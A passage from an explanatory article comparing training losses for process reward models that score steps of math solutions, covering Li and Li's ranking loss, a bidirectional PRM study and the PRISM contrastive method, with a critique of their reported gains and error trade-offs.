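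Li and Li checked this by sampling 32 continuations from every step of 256 solutions, using Llama-3.1-70B as a stand-in for the ideal policy. Continuations from correct steps generally succeeded more than half the time, and those from incorrect steps less than 15% of the time.

The loss compares each correct step with the correct steps before it and with all the incorrect ones. For a correct step with score Q_c, the term is

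−log [e^(Q_c) / (1 + Σ e^(Q of correct steps up to c) + Σ e^(Q of incorrect steps + ζ))]

The 1 in the denominator is e^0, which represents the starting point before any step. Li and Li fix that starting point's score at 0 and give it a similar term of its own. The number ζ is the gap required between the scores of correct and incorrect steps, much like the margin term in Llama 2's reward model.

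Suppose the correct line 12/3 = 4 scores 1 and the incorrect line 4 × 2 = 6 scores −2. With ζ = 4, the loss is 3.53, and it drops to 0.48 if the incorrect line's score falls to −6. With ζ = 0, the loss would be 0.48 with the incorrect line still at −2.

Because the starting point is fixed at 0, adding a constant to every step's score changes this loss, so the loss partly constrains the overall level of the scores. The fixed starting point also lets the network learn from a solution with no mistakes, but it learns only that the steps should score above 0 and that each should score higher than the one before. The network can't satisfy the loss from a step's position alone, since scores should rise through a correct solution but fall once an incorrect one goes wrong.

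To compare the losses, Li and Li trained reward models on the *Math-Shepherd* data, whose labels come from sampled continuations, and had them choose among 8 to 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem. Averaged over the five sample sizes, the accuracies were:

| Model writing the solutions | Cross-entropy | Ranking, ζ = 4 | Ranking, ζ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 38.5 | 40.8 | 35.6 |
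| MuggleMath-13B | 33.7 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 41.8 | 47.8 | 45.0 |

The paper's headline improvement, from 39.8% to 51.4%, is the most favourable case, with Llama's solutions, 128 samples and ζ = 2. In the last column, where no gap is required, ranking did worse than cross-entropy for two of the three models, although those runs used about 11% less training data. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the wide gap ζ requires between correct and incorrect steps, rather than from comparing steps.

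An example from the paper shows a strength and a weakness of ranking. In a seven-step solution to an equation, the first error is in step 4. At that step, the cross-entropy model's probability falls from 0.85 to 0.63, while the ranking model's score, passed through a sigmoid, falls from 0.48 to 0.004. The ranking model therefore marks the error far more clearly. But with the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would also reject step 1, which is correct but scores only 0.42. The cross-entropy model would not reject a step until step 6, two steps after the error.

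### Three losses on the same labels

A year later, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison with the same data and the same sampled solutions. Their paper, *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, mainly tests a network that reads each solution backwards as well as forwards, but its baselines are ordinary process reward models trained with cross-entropy, squared error and Li and Li's ranking loss.

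The first two columns below show accuracy at choosing solutions, averaged over three base models and three models that wrote the solutions. The last column shows F1 on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first error, averaged over its four parts for one base model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Loss | Choosing, MATH500 | Choosing, GSM-Plus | Finding errors, ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 29.7 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
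| Squared error | 32.2 | 56.4 | 21.3 |
| Ranking | 32.2 | 56.8 | 23.8 |

Cross-entropy was the worst loss for choosing solutions and the best overall for finding errors. This fits the difference between the tasks, since choosing a solution requires only that the scores be in the right order, while reporting an error requires a cut-off score. But on GSM8K, the easiest part of ProcessBench, cross-entropy came last at finding errors with 37.8, and squared error came first with 50.7.

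Squared error is also a pointwise loss, yet models trained with it chose solutions about as well as those trained with the ranking loss. The lack of comparisons between steps therefore doesn't explain why cross-entropy did worse in this experiment.

The later results also suggest caution about the size of Li and Li's gains. Both groups trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. In Li and Li's tests, ranking with ζ = 4 beat cross-entropy on MATH500 by an average of 3.5 points, and by 6 points on Llama's solutions. In the later tests, those gaps were 1.5 and 0.3 points. When the network processed text in both directions, all three losses scored within a point of each other at choosing MATH500 solutions (35.0, 36.0 and 35.4), but cross-entropy still did best at finding errors.

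### Why classifiers approve too many steps

PRISM, which Agrawal and colleagues published in June 2026, is the most direct attempt to replace classification with comparisons. They start from the imbalance in PRM800K, where 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because one wrong step makes the whole solution incorrect.

Because of this imbalance, a classifier that can't tell whether a step is correct minimises cross-entropy by outputting the base rate, 0.73. That probability is accurate, but it is above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the step passes. In matched pairs, every correct step comes with an incorrect one after the same prefix, so the base rate doesn't help tell them apart.

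Agrawal and colleagues measured the result on PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level judgements. The model they started from, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, approved 69.3% of incorrect steps (its false-positive rate) but rejected only 4.3% of correct ones (its false-negative rate).

They then fine-tuned this model twice on the same correct and incorrect steps, once with each loss. Pointwise training lowered the false-positive rate to 67.3% (8,836 incorrect steps approved), and contrastive training lowered it to 61.8% (8,112). This is the paper's cleanest evidence for the contrastive loss, since only the loss changed. But they don't report false-negative rates for these two models. Any classifier can lower its false-positive rate by raising its cut-off, so without both rates we can't tell how much of the difference comes from better judgement and how much from greater strictness.

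### The full recipe

PRISM adds two more components. The first, temporal lookahead, makes new pairs by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong continuation of the current prefix. In the pens problem, the prefix might be the question alone, with 12/3 = 4 as the correct next step and 4 × 2 = 8 as the incorrect one. The second equation is true, but nothing before it explains where the 4 came from. Temporal lookahead raised the number of pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000 without new human labels.

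It also changes what the model learns, because a premature step now counts as wrong even if it contains no error. That may be sensible when a solution skips something important. But a capable policy can often combine two easy steps into one, and a model trained this way might penalise it for doing so.

The second part of the method is a curriculum that presents pairs from easiest to hardest. The researchers measure difficulty by the gap between the model's own scores for a pair, which run from 0 to 1. Training starts with gaps above 0.5 and finishes with gaps between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers discard pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round because they consider them usually too difficult to learn from reliably, which leaves about 132,000 pairs. Discarding the misranked pairs is an odd choice for a method meant to stop models from overrating incorrect steps, since it removes the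 cases where an incorrect step outranks a correct one.

| Training | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pointwise loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Contrastive loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Full PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The full recipe removed almost a third of the false positives and roughly tripled the false negatives. The reported rates and precision imply that about 86% of the steps in the benchmark are correct, so the second change affects more steps than the first. Out of 1,000 steps, the original model would approve 97 incorrect ones and reject 37 correct ones. PRISM would approve 66 incorrect ones and reject 109 correct ones, so it would make more mistakes in total.

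Some of the improvement is still real. When Agrawal and colleagues varied the cut-off, PRISM offered a better trade-off between false positives and false negatives than the original model, which a stricter cut-off alone couldn't achieve. The overall PRMBench score, which isn't a simple count of mistakes, rose from 65.5 to 68.0. In a second model, ReasonEval-7B, false positives similarly fell from 78.8% to 61.7% between the first and last rounds of the curriculum, while false negatives rose from 4.2% to 13.6%.

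### How false positives limit best-of-N

Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on which mistakes do more damage. Agrawal and colleagues argue that false positives do, and prove it for a simplified version of best-of-N sampling. Suppose a reward model only approves or rejects each solution, and the user receives one of the approved solutions. A share p of the solutions is correct, and the reward model approves every correct solution but also a share α of the incorrect ones. As N grows, the chance that the user gets a correct solution approaches

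p/(p + (1 − p)α)

For example, suppose a language model solves a problem half the time and α is 0.2. Out of 100 solutions, the reward model accepts all 50 correct ones and 10 of the 50 incorrect ones. Choosing among these 60 gives a correct solution 83% of the time. Drawing 1,000 solutions instead of 100 doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. Halving α to 0.1 raises the limit to 91%.

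Now suppose the reward model never approves an incorrect solution but rejects a fifth of the correct ones. Each sample then has a 40% chance of being approved. With ten samples, the chance that none is approved is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so more sampling almost completely makes up for the false negatives.

This contrast is clearest when only one kind of error occurs. When both occur, false negatives also lower the ceiling, because they remove correct solutions from the approved pool. In the first example, rejecting a fifth of the correct solutions leaves 40 correct and 10 incorrect, which lowers the ceiling from 83% to 80%. PRISM would still raise the ceiling, from 37% to 44%, if its error rates on steps also applied to whole solutions and 30% of solutions were correct.

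Real reward models also give scores, so best-of-N picks the highest-scoring solution rather than a random approved one. The limit then depends on whether the highest scores go to correct solutions, which you can't tell from the false-positive rate at one cut-off.

### Does PRISM help in practice?

Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM improved best-of-N by up to 33% and guided beam search by up to 22%. In guided beam search, the reward model picks the most promising partial solutions to extend. Part of this evidence comes from only 100 MATH-500 problems, where an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points.

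They also combined the scores with majority voting, so their results depend on how high the scores are overall as well as on their order. But they justify the contrastive loss by treating the average score as irrelevant.

Results on ProcessBench were less favourable. After the last reported round of the curriculum, F1 had risen slightly on GSM8K, from 81.8 to 82.4, and barely changed on MATH, from 77.2 to 77.0. It fell on the harder sets, from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench and from 66.1 to 64.8 on Omni-MATH. The OlympiadBench score fell because PRISM classified only 72.6% of the correct solutions as correct, down from 85.5%, even though it located the error in 58.5% of the flawed solutions, up from 54.6%. A correct solution has many steps, and PRISM misclassifies the whole solution if it wrongly flags any one of them.

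The results in reinforcement learning are uneven. Agrawal and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, once with the original reward model and once with PRISM:

| Benchmark | Original reward model | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2 | 42.5 |
| MATH-500 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| AMC | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Minerva | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Olympiad | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| AIME | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gain on GSM8K is large, but the policy solves few of the harder problems with either reward model. No run uses a reward model trained pointwise on the same pairs, so the gain could come from the extra training data instead of the contrastive loss.

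The paper's theoretical argument doesn't settle the question either. According to its theorem, if a contrastive model and a pointwise model approve the same share of correct steps, the contrastive model approves no more incorrect ones. But the proof assumes that contrastive training raises the score of every correct step by some amount δ and lowers the score of every incorrect step by δ, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. The researchers justify it with a plot showing that the scores of incorrect steps fell. If the scores of correct steps had risen, fewer of them would have fallen below the cut-off, but PRISM rejected 12.7% of correct steps, more than twice as many as the model trained with the pointwise loss on 132,000 pairs.
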